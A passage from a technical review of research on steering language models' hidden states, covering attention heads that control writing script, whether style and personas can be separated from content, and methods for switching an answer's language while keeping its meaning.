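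The heads are enough to change the script, but the model can usually keep to the expected script without them. When the researchers set the outputs of the top ten heads to zero, only 20% of answers to native-script prompts switched to Latin letters, and no romanized answers switched to native script.

Many of the same heads ranked highly for both Hindi and Arabic. Patching them also changed the script in most of five further languages, including Russian, Greek and Japanese. The patched outputs came from prompts in the language being tested, so for Russian the heads supplied a signal taken from Cyrillic text. The languages therefore share the heads that control script, but the signal in those heads may differ between languages. This may be why patching gives Russian in Cyrillic, while the averaged steering vector cannot determine which non-Latin script the model uses.

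Results were weaker in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers suspect that the larger model spreads the job over more than the ten heads they tested.

### Is Latin script special, or only the default?

*The Latin Substrate* concludes that a compact mechanism produces non-Latin scripts, while Latin output comes from small contributions across the model, because the model uses Latin script by default. The sizes of the single-head effects support this, but the rates of script change are weaker evidence than they seem. Effects towards the native script were several times larger than effects towards Latin, so they dominated the ranking of heads. A head with effects of 2 towards the native script and 0 towards Latin would rank far above one with effects of 0.2 and 0.3, even if the second mattered more for Latin output. The researchers therefore tested Latin output mostly with heads chosen for their influence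 on native scripts. Patching the heads that matter most for Latin output would be a fairer comparison.

Small effects from single heads can also mean that many heads do the same job and compensate when one is lost. Together they would then form a robust mechanism for keeping the native script once the prompt has established it, rather than a diffuse mechanism for writing Latin.

The asymmetry may also have more to do with English than with Latin letters. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) identifies attention heads that control the language of a translation. With 1% of its heads set to zero, Gemma 3 12B could no longer keep to the target language when translating from English into ten other languages, five of which use Latin letters. It still stayed in English when translating into English. If the default were Latin script rather than English, a model should not need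 special heads to write French or Swahili.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a similar pattern across layers. They took the last token's hidden state from prompts that asked for a translation into English and copied it into prompts that asked for other languages. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the output began to switch to English when they copied the state at layers 15 to 16, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. The model settled on a specific language other than English only around layer 24. These results are consistent with the model defaulting to English until later layers override it. The script heads in Llama are also in the later layers.

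Testing a model trained mainly on Russian could distinguish the two explanations from a third, that Latin letters are special in themselves. If the compact mechanism is for leaving the default script, such a model should need a mechanism like this to write in Latin letters but not in Cyrillic.

### Does anything else change with the script?

The claim that steering largely preserves meaning rests on a test in the paper's appendix. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, rated the steered answers for relevance and coherence from 0 (unrelated text or gibberish) to 2 (clearly relevant and coherent), following the method of *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the language of a model's output. The ratings measured whether each answer suited the question, not whether it matched what the model would have written without steering, so completely different advice on time management could still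 score 2. Qwen3-8B may also understand romanized Hindi less well than Devanagari, which would lower the scores of answers steered into the Latin script for reasons unrelated to the steering.

The appendix also gives examples of head patching, and these show changes that the ratings would miss. They come from Llama 3.1 8B, with the top ten heads for Arabic:

| Prompt | Without patching | With patching |
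|---|---|---|
| "Tell me a short story", Marathi in Devanagari | A bird in a tree, in Marathi | A boy called Ravi, in romanized Hindi |
| The same in romanized Marathi | A recipe with 5–6 ingredients, in romanized Hindi | A speciality of Gujarat, in Marathi in Devanagari |
| "What is the best Greek food?", romanized Greek | Garbled remarks about the word for "best" | A sensible start to an answer, in Greek letters |
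| A question about a Thai mountain, in Thai script | A description in Thai script | A similar description, still in Thai script |

In the first example, the language and the story changed along with the script. Romanized Hindi is probably much more common in the training text than romanized Marathi, so switching to Latin letters also moved the model towards Hindi.

In the second example, the Marathi word for "story", romanized as "gosht", looks like the Hindi word for "meat", and the model interpreted the prompt as being about food. Patching changed both the script and the language, but the misreading remained. The patched heads evidently affect how the model writes, not how it interprets the question.

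In the Greek example, patching the model to use Greek letters also improved its Greek. It still spelled the word for "food" as φαγίτο instead of φαγητό, because it was working from the romanized "fagito", which does not show which Greek letter stands for the "i". The overall improvement means that the script of an answer can affect its quality, which is a form of functional entanglement, but a few examples cannot show how often this happens.

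Researchers could measure the side effects of steering a model's script better by asking it to copy a given sentence than by asking it open questions. They would know the right answer in both scripts, so they could count any change in the words other than the script as an error.

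## Can style be separated from content?

With a fixed table, researchers can change the script of a Serbian sentence and know that its content is the same. Translation is less exact, but a bilingual reader can check whether it preserves the meaning. Style has no conversion table. Someone has to rewrite the text, and the rewrite may say something different. Take the sentence "The drug lowers blood pressure":

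| Change | Rewritten sentence | Is it true in the same situations? |
|---|---|---|
| More formal | The medication reduces blood pressure. | Yes, or very nearly |
| Hedged | The drug may lower blood pressure. | No, it leaves open that the drug does nothing |
| More emphatic | The drug slashes blood pressure! | No, it is false if the effect is small |
| More detailed | The drug lowers blood pressure by a tenth. | No, it is false if the effect is larger or smaller |

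Only the formal version keeps the claim intact. The hedged version can't be converted back, because a reader can't tell whether the original writer was certain. A steering vector built from pairs of confident and hedged sentences represents both tone and degree of certainty, and no method can separate the two using those pairs alone.

### What counts as style?

Researchers use the word "style" for different things. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), the styles are emotions such as joy, anger and disgust. Methods for separating style from content usually treat sentiment as style too. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, point out that it is just as reasonable to call sentiment content, since turning a good review into a bad one changes what the reader learns. They define content for each application as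 whatever must not change, and treat the rest as style. For an instructor rewriting a course description, the subject and prerequisites are content, while formality and directness are style.

However style is defined, a vector meant to represent it may also contain content. Wibisono and Wang tested two published style embeddings, which are single vectors meant to capture the style of a whole text. They used one-sentence reviews that were equally likely to be about food or drink and, independently, to be positive or negative, so a classifier could not infer topic from sentiment or sentiment from topic. The classifier could identify the sentiment perfectly from either embedding, as intended. It could also tell food from drink with 97% accuracy for one embedding and 96% for the other, where guessing would give 50%.

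### Sentence structure and meaning

Researchers can hold sentence structure fixed more easily than any other part of style. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) collected about 2,000 pairs of short English sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. One pair is "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

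They averaged the hidden states of sentences with the same sequence to get a syntax vector, in which the differences in meaning should mostly cancel out. To get a meaning vector for each sentence, they averaged the hidden states of its translations into six languages, including Turkish, Arabic and Chinese. They then projected one of these vectors out of the sentence's own hidden state and ran two tests. One was whether a classifier could identify the sequence of parts of speech. The other was whether the sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest to it. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at the best layer for each test:

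| Vector projected out | Sequence identified | Paraphrase in the closest three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Syntax | 10% | 90% |
| Meaning of a random sentence | 85% | 83% |
| Syntax of a random sentence | 81% | 85% |

By these tests, structure and meaning can be separated well. Removing the structure made paraphrases easier to find, perhaps because sentences with the same structure had interfered with the search.

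Another measure shows a less clean separation. It compares two matched sets of sentences, such as originals and their paraphrases, and scores how well nearest neighbours in one set correspond to those in the other. Removing meaning hardly affected the score for sentences with matching structure, but removing structure clearly lowered the score for paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing structure also removes information that matters for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

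Another possible explanation would also fit the improved search for paraphrases. Sentences with the same structure may tend to get the same kind of paraphrase, for example from active to passive. The neighbours would then match partly because of structure, and removing the structure would lower the score even if no meaning was lost.

The sentences had at most ten words, and the syntax and meaning vectors together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the middle-layer hidden states. The researchers also did not intervene while the model was writing, so the results show what can be read from hidden states but not how changing an answer's style affects its content.

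### Style and truthfulness in the same attention heads

Truthfulness is a useful aspect of content to test, because a change of style should not make a true answer false. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, steered Qwen1.5-14B-Chat to answer questions in the style of Shakespeare or, in Chinese, of the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They first trained two probes on each attention head, one to distinguish stylized answers from ordinary answers with the same meaning, and the other to distinguish true answers from false ones. Some heads were among the most accurate for both probes, but many of the cosines between style and truth directions were close to zero.

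A head's output has many coordinates, so the head can be sensitive to two properties whose directions are perpendicular. If style moves the output along (1, 0) and truth moves it along (0, 1), a probe can detect each one perfectly. A probe's accuracy depends on how far the property moves the output compared with the output's other variation, not on the angle between the two directions.

The near-zero cosines are also weaker evidence against interference than they seem, because they compare a style direction in one head with a truth direction in another, and each head has its own coordinate system. The model multiplies each head's output by a matrix specific to that head before adding it to the residual stream. If style lay along (1, 0) in one head and truth along (0, 1) in another, their cosine would be zero, but the two matrices could still map both to the same direction in the residual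 stream.

Cosines within a single head are more meaningful. Using them, Shen and colleagues found that style and truth overlap more in heads sensitive to both than in other heads. The evidence is weaker than they report, because their t statistic of 2.7 gives a p-value of at least about 0.007, not 0.0011.

Their method, StyliTruth, separates the two properties in three steps:

1. In each selected head, it takes the differences between stylized and ordinary answers and finds the few directions that account for most of them. It does the same for true and false answers.
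2. In heads that are sensitive to both, it projects the style directions out of the truth differences before looking for truth directions, so that the two sets are perpendicular.
3. While the model writes, it adds both style and truth directions. The push at each token is larger the further the head's output is from that of an average stylized or truthful answer.

In the two-dimensional example from the start, style lies along u = (1, 0) and truth along v = (0.6, 0.8). The second step projects out u, which leaves (0, 1) as the new truth direction, so steering along it no longer changes the style coordinate. But steering style along u still changes the truth value that any later layer reads along v. If the style edit damages truthfulness, the method has to compensate by steering towards truth.

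The table compares StyliTruth with plain mean-difference steering and with DRESS, an earlier method that finds and steers only style directions. Similarity is the average cosine between embeddings of the original and stylized answers.

| Style | Method | Recognized as stylized | Similarity to original | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dream of the Red Chamber* | Mean difference | 96% | 0.49 | 29% |
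| *Dream of the Red Chamber* | DRESS | 99% | 0.49 | 31% |
| *Dream of the Red Chamber* | StyliTruth | 91% | 0.66 | 50% |
| Shakespeare | Mean difference | 81% | 0.62 | 14% |
| Shakespeare | DRESS | 98% | 0.82 | 33% |
| Shakespeare | StyliTruth | 98% | 0.84 | 39% |

The truth scores are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests there were only 72 test questions. If so, StyliTruth's lead over DRESS is 14 answers in Chinese but only four for Shakespeare. Part of the lead must come from pushing towards truth, which DRESS does not do. But in Chinese, StyliTruth scored only 32% without the separation step, so separating the directions seems to help too.

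The comparison doesn't include an unsteered model, so it is unclear how much the style itself reduces truthfulness. The closest substitute is a method that barely changed the style of its Chinese answers. Only 8% of those answers passed as stylized, and 60% were true and informative.

Some of the loss may also come from answers becoming less clear. When asked whether birds can add, the steered model gave an answer that the paper presents as untruthful, beginning "N neth erst been documented that fowls of the feathered sort can add". This could easily be a garbled denial that birds can add, and that denial would be true.

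### Three heads for persona

Personas raise the problem of definition again, because they combine a way of speaking with a choice of what to say. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). For each, they took the mean difference between a model's answers under instructions to adopt the persona and under neutral instructions.

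They followed this vector through the layers. It changed direction sharply after the attention block of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, then kept its new direction. They then scored each head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution to the persona vector with the whole attention block's contribution. This comparison uses the heads' outputs after their matrices have converted them to residual stream coordinates, so it avoids the problem with comparing directions across heads. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas.

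To check what the heads do, Izawa and colleagues instructed Qwen to adopt a persona and set the outputs of the top heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in layers 15 and 19 as well. The persona scores fell sharply, while zeroing random heads had no such effect. Coherence ratings and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed stable.

The stable MMLU scores are weak evidence that the heads do not affect factual content. In another experiment in the same paper, steering Qwen changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths that had made the model's free text incoherent. A test that does not detect this breakdown could easily miss a few changed facts. The coherence ratings are better evidence because they penalize invented facts, but they do not compare the claims in an answer with those the model would otherwise have made.

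Steering just the three heads also harmed coherence less than steering the residual stream. For humour in Qwen, steering the heads could reach an average persona score of 60.7 while keeping coherence at 80 out of 100 or above, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the layer's feed-forward block. Six personas were each strengthened and suppressed, giving 12 tests per model, and steering the three heads did best in 11 of them in Qwen and 9 in Llama.

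The three exceptions in Llama were strengthening the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after the attention block scored 56.3, against 38.5 for the three heads. This makes sense if the heads mainly control manner, because a hallucinating persona has to invent facts and a sycophantic one has to agree with the user. But in Qwen the three heads worked best even for hallucination, so the pattern may be specific to Llama.

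The heads may also carry the instruction to play a role, rather than style itself. Every vector came from contrasting persona instructions with neutral ones, which could explain why the same heads scored highest for personas as different as evil and humorous. In two larger models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, Izawa and colleagues found such heads spread over several layers.

### What happens to content as steering gets stronger?

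Summaries allow a direct check on content, because a rater can compare them with the original text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the summaries of 13 models for sentiment, readability, toxicity and topic, using mean differences from 100 pairs of texts for most properties. In one check, GPT-5 mini rated summaries from 0 to 1 at different steering strengths, with readability evidently the steered property. The ratings are averages over 250 summaries:

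| Steering strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

As the steering strength rose from −1 to 1, the summaries went from complex to simple, while faithfulness stayed within 0.04 of its normal level. Readability therefore separates from content quite well over this range. Stronger steering towards simplicity at first made the summaries hardly any simpler, and then made them less simple. Fluency fell faster than faithfulness, which suggests that strong steering disrupts the model's writing in general rather than trading accuracy for simplicity.

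Even so, a high average can hide changes in what a text claims. In one example, Llama 3.2 3B summarized a news story in which the president of the World Bank warned that the United States was days away from causing an economic disaster. With steering of −1 and a prompt asking for complex language, the model turned the warning into a statement of fact, writing that the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity".

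Sentiment should be harder to change without affecting content, because a positive summary of bad news has to include good news that the source may not contain. In another example, the unsteered Llama 3.2 1B wrote that the airline Finnair had to backtrack on its claim not to fly over Ukraine after criticism on social media. When steered towards positive sentiment, the model wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

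To measure this, Braun and colleagues counted contradictions of the source in 25 summaries per setting. At a strength of −1.5, steering for sentiment raised the count from 4 to 10 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, and steering for readability raised it from 4 to 7. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the count rose from 1 to 3 for sentiment and from 1 to 2 for readability. They conclude that steering for sentiment is significantly more prone to such errors. The difference is in the expected direction, but 25 summaries per setting are too few to establish it.

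Prompting the models to change style had little effect on the quality of the summaries, and in larger models it controlled style about as well as steering did. Since models can change their style and still follow the source, the damage from strong steering comes at least partly from adding the same vector at every token. That damage does not prove that style and content are inseparable in the hidden states.

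### Which styles work best?

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) make the widest comparison of styles in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They built steering vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using answers to the same questions under instructions to use or avoid each style. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that produced the style most strongly while keeping average coherence at or above 75 out of 100.

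| Among the ten most effective in both models | Among the ten least effective in both models |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Rhyme |
| Step-by-step structure | Screenplay |
| Formal tone | Third-person perspective |
| Informal tone | Question-and-answer style |
| Rhetorical questions | Conditional expressions |
| Capitals for emphasis | Tweet style |

Other styles depended on the model. Emoji worked well in Qwen but not in Llama, and onomatopoeia the other way round.

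Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that affect the whole text and resemble what models often write anyway. A rhyme depends on particular words at the ends of lines, while steering adds the same vector at every token. This mismatch may be why steering failed to produce rhyme, so the failure does not mean that rhyme is entangled with content.

Success in these tests also does not show that the content survived, because the judges scored only style and coherence. Wibisono and Wang provide some direct evidence for formality. They used SONAR, a model that converts a sentence into a vector and back, and moved the vectors of informal comments step by step towards formality. "if u dnt u'll rgret it" became "If you do not, you will be sorry for it", which keeps the meaning. But "umm no stop asking dumb questions!" became "Humpty, no. Stop asking stupid questions.",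 which replaces "umm" with a name.

Formality and moderate changes in readability are the best candidates for separation from content. Models can produce both reliably without needing to change any claim, and where researchers have compared the content, most of it stayed the same. Layout, such as bullet points, can probably be separated too, but the content still needs checking. Sentiment and personas such as sycophancy can also be steered, but they depend partly on what a text says, so a successful edit should change some content. There is little evidence on hedging. The closest of the 36 styles is conditional expressions, which were among the hardest to steer.

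When Subbiah and colleagues applied the style vectors to writing emails and summaries, many became much less effective, particularly in summaries. They used a different judge and rating scale for these tasks, which may account for part of the drop. Combining up to four vectors also weakened the styles and made the text less coherent. Making the vectors perpendicular before adding them did not solve this.

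### How much depends on the contrast pairs?

A vector for style can only be as specific as the pairs of texts that define it. Wibisono and Wang make this dependence explicit in a method that splits a text's embedding into a content part and a style part. They train a network to give texts with the same content the same content part, and texts with the same style the same style part. The network must also be able to reconstruct the original embedding from the two parts. They prove that if the network meets all three conditions perfectly, and content and style vary independently, the separation is perfect. But the proof takes the pairs as given, so "style" means whatever the same-style pairs have in common.

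The method worked on simple data. On the food and drink reviews, a classifier predicted topic from the content part with 100% accuracy, but sentiment with only 53%, close to chance. From the style part, accuracy was 52% for topic and 100% for sentiment.

The researchers then used 20,000 real news headlines. For each one, Llama 3.1 8B wrote one headline with the same content in a different style, and another in the same style but about a university. For the second, it was instructed to keep the original's grammatical structure. For example, "Whoopi Goldberg tells racist fantasy fans to 'get a job'" became "Academic critics advise entitled student protesters to 'secure a scholarship'".

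The network learned to reconstruct the embeddings well, but its style part captured mostly the grammatical skeleton. When given "West Australians boast about their abundance of lettuce" to rewrite in the style of "How to invest in sustainable food: Six best fund idea", it produced "How to farm in Australian wildlife: Sexy New Zealand". This output copies the pattern of the target headline but doesn't mention lettuce. Wibisono and Wang explain that two headlines with the same skeleton probably have the same style, but that headlines can also share a style without sharing a skeleton. The training data had no examples of headlines that matched only in style.

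The pairs that were supposed to share content had problems too. In the same-content version of the Whoopi Goldberg headline, "racist fantasy fans" became "Fans of Racist Fantasy", which makes the fantasy racist instead of the fans. "Get a job" became "Seek Employment Opportunities", which loses the insult. A network trained on such pairs learns to treat these changes in meaning as style.

Results were better on a narrower dataset of one-sentence restaurant reviews. The researchers treated sentiment as content and again asked for same-style pairs with the same grammatical structure. They rewrote each of ten reviews in the style of 100 others. The rewrites' average sentiment kept the right sign for nine of the ten reviews, but a complaint about over-salted chicken came out mildly positive. The style that the network separated was still mostly sentence structure, which Acevedo and colleagues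 had also found easy to separate.

In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) looked for style directions without using pairs. They had a model answer the same prompt 30 times with some randomness and averaged the hidden states of each answer. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the answers varied most. They had Llama 3 8B name each direction by comparing texts steered to its two ends. To see whether people care about these directions, the researchers asked eight people which aspects of style they would like to control for each of 20 prompts.

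In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the directions matched something people had asked for, such as formality or sarcasm. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat only 35.3% did, because its answers varied mostly in structure. That is no better than the 38.4% that Mallavarapu and Gu got by analysing embeddings of the text without looking inside a model. Their embedding method mostly picked up length and vocabulary. The matching was fairly loose, so "snarkiness" could count as "sarcasm". A method without pairs therefore still does not settle what style is, because its result depends on how a particular model's answers vary.

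Researchers could measure how much the pairs affect a style vector by building two vectors for the same style from sets of pairs written independently by different people. If the vectors pointed in similar directions and changed the same claims in the same source texts, they would probably reflect the style itself. Any differences would show how much the vectors depended on the way each set was written.

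## Can the language of an answer be changed while its meaning is kept?

Researchers have found several ways to make a model answer in another language by changing its hidden states. For widely used languages, these methods usually switch the language. It is much less clear whether the answers keep their meaning, because most studies measure meaning in ways that can miss a changed number or an added "not".

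### Three ways to switch the language

The simplest method is mean-difference steering, here with the means of two languages at one layer:

h′ = h + α × (target mean − source mean) / length of that difference

The division gives the difference a length of 1, so α is the distance each hidden state moves. *CLaS-Bench* uses means over 10 million tokens of web text per language. These texts are not translations of each other, so the difference can also reflect topics that are more common in one language than the other.

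Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, first filter the mean hidden states. They find the 100 directions that best separate the languages, then keep only those that a classifier uses to recognize the two languages.

Another method changes SAE features. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, passed 1,000 English sentences and their translations through an SAE and looked for the features whose average activation differed most between the languages. They then changed one feature at one layer:

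h′ = h + Δ × d

Here d is the feature's direction in the decoder, and Δ is the feature's average activation on the target language minus its average on English. Andrylie and colleagues change many features at once, in the output of the feed-forward blocks at every layer. For each feature, they add α × m × d, where m is the highest activation they recorded for that feature. A positive α activates a language's features and a negative α suppresses them.

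The third method changes the neurons that the LAPE score associates with each language. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and āᵢ is its average on text in the target language, the rule is

aᵢ′ = aᵢ + α × āᵢ for neurons of the target language

aᵢ′ = 0 for neurons of other languages (optional)

A variant replaces the activation with α × āᵢ instead of adding to it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so this method also amounts to adding vectors to the hidden state. The main difference is that it does so in many layers at once.

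### What happens when researchers change SAE features?

Chou and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B while it continued 500 English prompts. For each language and layer, they tried the three features with the largest differences and reported the best result. A language identification program, fastText, checked the output. For comparison, they asked the instruction-tuned version of the model to write in each language. Similarity in the table is the cosine between sentence embeddings of the English prompt and the output:

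| Language | Switched by steering | Switched by asking | Similarity, steering | Similarity, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.40 | 0.48 |

A single feature can switch the language more reliably than a plain request. Steering preserved similarity in meaning best in layers 29 to 36 of the model's 42 for Spanish and French, and at roughly similar depths for Chinese and Japanese. Steering in early layers had little effect.

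Steering a model to answer in another language can also change the meaning of its answer. Without steering, the model continued "Artificial intelligence is important because" by saying that AI can help solve problems people could not solve otherwise. The Chinese version made a similar point about speed and efficiency. The Spanish version was fluent, but its reason was about human intelligence rather than AI. It said that AI is important because it is "the intelligence that human beings have", and that no other animal can have it. It mentioned AI again only at the end, to say that we have to talk about it.

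Andrylie and colleagues measured how steering Llama 3.2 1B affects its ability to predict text in 15 languages. Suppressing a language's features mainly raised perplexity on that language. Activating them had little effect on perplexity for that language but could greatly raise it for others. These results are consistent with the features controlling which language the model writes. If someone activates the German features while the model is predicting French text, German words become more likely and the correct French words become less likely.

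They also had the model write 100 texts without a prompt for each language and steering strength. Stronger steering put the target language into more of the texts but also made more of them incoherent. With the German features activated, the model wrote a Python program with code in English and printed text in German, as a German programmer might. With the Chinese features activated, it repeated an instruction to use Python 3.5.

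Some language features respond most strongly to particular topics or styles. Andrylie and colleagues found Korean features that respond most to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. One Portuguese feature responds most to "Brazil" and one Thai feature to "Thailand". Two English features differ in style, with one for conversation and one for formal or factual writing. All of these features are active on most text in their language, so the topics and styles describe only their strongest activations. But the steering rule scales each feature by its highest activation, so strong steering could push the text towards these topics as well as the language, though nobody has tested this directly.

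Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, also found overlap between languages. They ranked features by their average activation on one language minus their average on the others, then projected out the top two for each language. Removing a language's features mostly harmed predictions in that language. But in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing the French features harmed predictions in Spanish too, while leaving Japanese almost unaffected.

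They then used the features to decide when to steer. Ordinary mean-difference steering changes every token, including those in languages that should be left alone. Deng and colleagues added the vector only at tokens where the top two features of the original language were active. Once the model has switched languages, those features should become less active, and the steering should mostly stop. It may not stop at once, because the features also respond to context. For example, a Korean noun activates the Spanish features more when it follows Spanish text.

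With this condition, Deng and colleagues could steer three layers and still do less damage than steering one layer unconditionally. Across 27 combinations of model and language, the conditional method switched the language more often in 21 and predicted other languages better in 25. The researchers did not check whether the new text kept the original meaning.

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards a target language and away from English with a method they call Neural FOXP2. They select features that are more active on Hindi or Spanish than on English and that make words in that language more likely when activated. At a few layers, they move these features towards their typical values for the target language and subtract the part that lies along a typical English pattern.

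In Llama 3 8B, the Hindi edit raised the total probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens from −0.55 to 0.30 at the start of answers. Changing the same number of random features raised it by 0.06. The Hindi edit hardly increased Spanish, so it is not a general switch away from English. Saha and colleagues write that the method improves translation, question answering and summarization, but the overall task score in their comparison fell by 0.01. This suggests little damage, although a single score cannot show which answers changed.

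### How do the methods compare?

*CLaS-Bench* tests the methods on the same 70 questions in 32 languages, steering towards each language in turn. It records how many answers are in the target language and how relevant they are, as rated by another language model. The table gives averages over all target languages:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, switched | Llama 3.1 8B, relevance | Aya Expanse 8B, switched | Aya Expanse 8B, relevance |
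|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 83.5% | 85.5% | 80.7% | 92.1% |
| Neurons | 80.2% | 80.0% | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| SAE features | 29.5% | 74.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Probe direction | 34.0% | 85.2% | 8.6% | 93.8% |
| Instruction in English | 54.8% | 88.5% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The benchmark combines the two measures with a harmonic mean, which is low if either measure is low. In Llama, the mean difference scored highest at 84.5, followed by neurons at 80.1 and the English instruction at 67.7. In Aya, which its developers built to be multilingual, the instruction scored highest at 90.2, followed by neurons at 84.2 and the mean difference at 83.1. Whether steering works better than an instruction therefore depends on how well the model follows the instruction. When told "Respond in English" after a question in another language, Llama answered in English only 3.7% of the time.

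The low score for SAE features does not contradict the high success rates of Chou and colleagues, who chose the best features and layers for four widely used languages in a different model. *CLaS-Bench* covered 32 languages and had SAEs for only five layers of Llama. Its SAE method scored 85.4 for Chinese but 10.0 for Japanese. The steering may also have been too weak, since the paper reports that SAE steering worked best at a strength of 15 but lists 5 among the settings for the main results.

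For languages with little training text, steering often fails even when an instruction works. Steering with the mean difference moved only 8.7% of Llama's answers into Maltese, compared with 94.8% for the English instruction.

The relevance score averages over all answers, including those that never switched language, so a method that does nothing would score very well. Steering Aya with probe directions comes close to doing nothing. One of the 32 versions of each question is already in the target language, so doing nothing should give about 3% of answers in that language.

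The average can be misleading, as the results for Swahili in Aya show. Changing neurons put 99.5% of answers into Swahili, with a relevance of 14.2%. The mean difference switched only 34.1% of answers, so its higher relevance of 77.5% may not mean that it preserves meaning better. The English instruction switched 98.8%, with a relevance of 48.0%. Aya evidently writes poor Swahili even when asked, so steering doesn't account for all of the lost relevance. But changing neurons switched about as many answers as the instruction did and made them much less relevant.

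### Why do strength and layer matter?

In the two-coordinate example of language and content, English sentence A was at (5, 2) and its Spanish translation at (−5, 2). Steering along the difference between the language means changes only the first coordinate:

| Strength α | New position of English A | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1, 2) | Still on the English side |
| 10 | (−5, 2) | Exactly at the Spanish translation |
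| 20 | (−15, 2) | Far beyond any Spanish text |

The content coordinate stays at 2, but the model may still write badly at a strength of 20 because its later layers never received such a state in training. Gibberish after strong steering is therefore weak evidence that language and content share a direction. In a real model, the right strength also varies from token to token, so a fixed strength will be too small for some tokens and too large for others.

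The best steering strength depends on the layer. In Llama, *CLaS-Bench* reports combined scores above 80 with a strength of 1 in early layers. Later layers needed stronger steering, and a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20 of 32. Strong steering made the answers much less coherent when applied in early layers but did little harm in later ones.

One likely reason is that hidden states usually get longer as each layer adds to them. If a state has length 10 in an early layer and 50 in a later one, adding a vector of length 5 changes the first by half its length and the second by a tenth. An early change also passes through more layers, which can turn a small shift into a large one. By a later layer, the model has already processed much of the content, and the edit can't disturb that processing. But if the edit is made close to the output, few layers remain to turn it into words.

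The best layer for a model also depends on how the state is changed. Chou and colleagues found that early layers hardly responded, but they changed only one feature, by the amount it naturally differs between the languages. *CLaS-Bench* moved the state along the whole difference between the language means, and its best setting in Aya was layer 4 of 32, with a strength of 10.

The results also depend on which tokens researchers steer. Lopo and colleagues shifted the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B while it read the prompt, while it wrote the answer, or both. On a 100-point measure of how consistently answers stayed in the requested language, the model scored 29.4 without steering, 65.7 with steering on the prompt, 71.4 on the answer and 78.9 on both. Steering both also needed the lowest strength, 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the answer alone and 0.8 for the prompt alone.

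### What do similarity scores miss?

Chou and colleagues conclude that steering can preserve meaning because the steered outputs stay fairly similar to their prompts, as measured by LaBSE, a sentence encoder trained to give translations similar vectors. They did not compare the steered outputs with what the model would have written without steering. An output can match the topic of the prompt and still make a different claim, as the Spanish text about human intelligence does. The researchers' reference value of 0.46 comes from comparing two unsteered English outputs with each other, so an equally high score between a prompt and an output does not show that the meaning survived.

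They also gave a similarity of 0 to every output in the wrong language, so the average similarity depends partly on how many outputs switched. Dividing each average by the share of outputs that switched gives the average similarity of the successful ones, which is between 0.46 and 0.52 for steering and between 0.74 and 0.78 for asking. Asking therefore kept the output much closer to the prompt in all four languages, including Chinese, where its reported score is lower. Some of this gap may come from the instruction-tuned model, which could be more likely to repeat words from the prompt.

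Lopo and colleagues used BERTScore to compare steered answers with reference answers, and had native speakers rate 30 samples for each direction. Steering from English to Thai got a BERTScore of 64.1, slightly above the 63.6 for Indonesian. But the native speakers rated the correctness of the Thai answers at 1.07 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.00 for the Indonesian answers. Thai answers to Thai questions scored only 1.13 even without steering, so the model was already too weak in Thai for steering to make its answers much worse. BERTScore did not reflect how poor the Thai answers were.

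Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, use the sentence "The doctor believes the treatment works" to illustrate how a small change can reverse a claim. Suppose that an encoder gives it the vector (10, 1, 0), with coordinates for topic, claim and wording, and that a steered model produces one of two Spanish sentences:

| Spanish output | Meaning | Vector | Cosine with the English |
|---|---|---|---|
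| A juicio del médico, el tratamiento da resultado | In the doctor's judgement, the treatment gets results | (10, 1, 3) | 0.96 |
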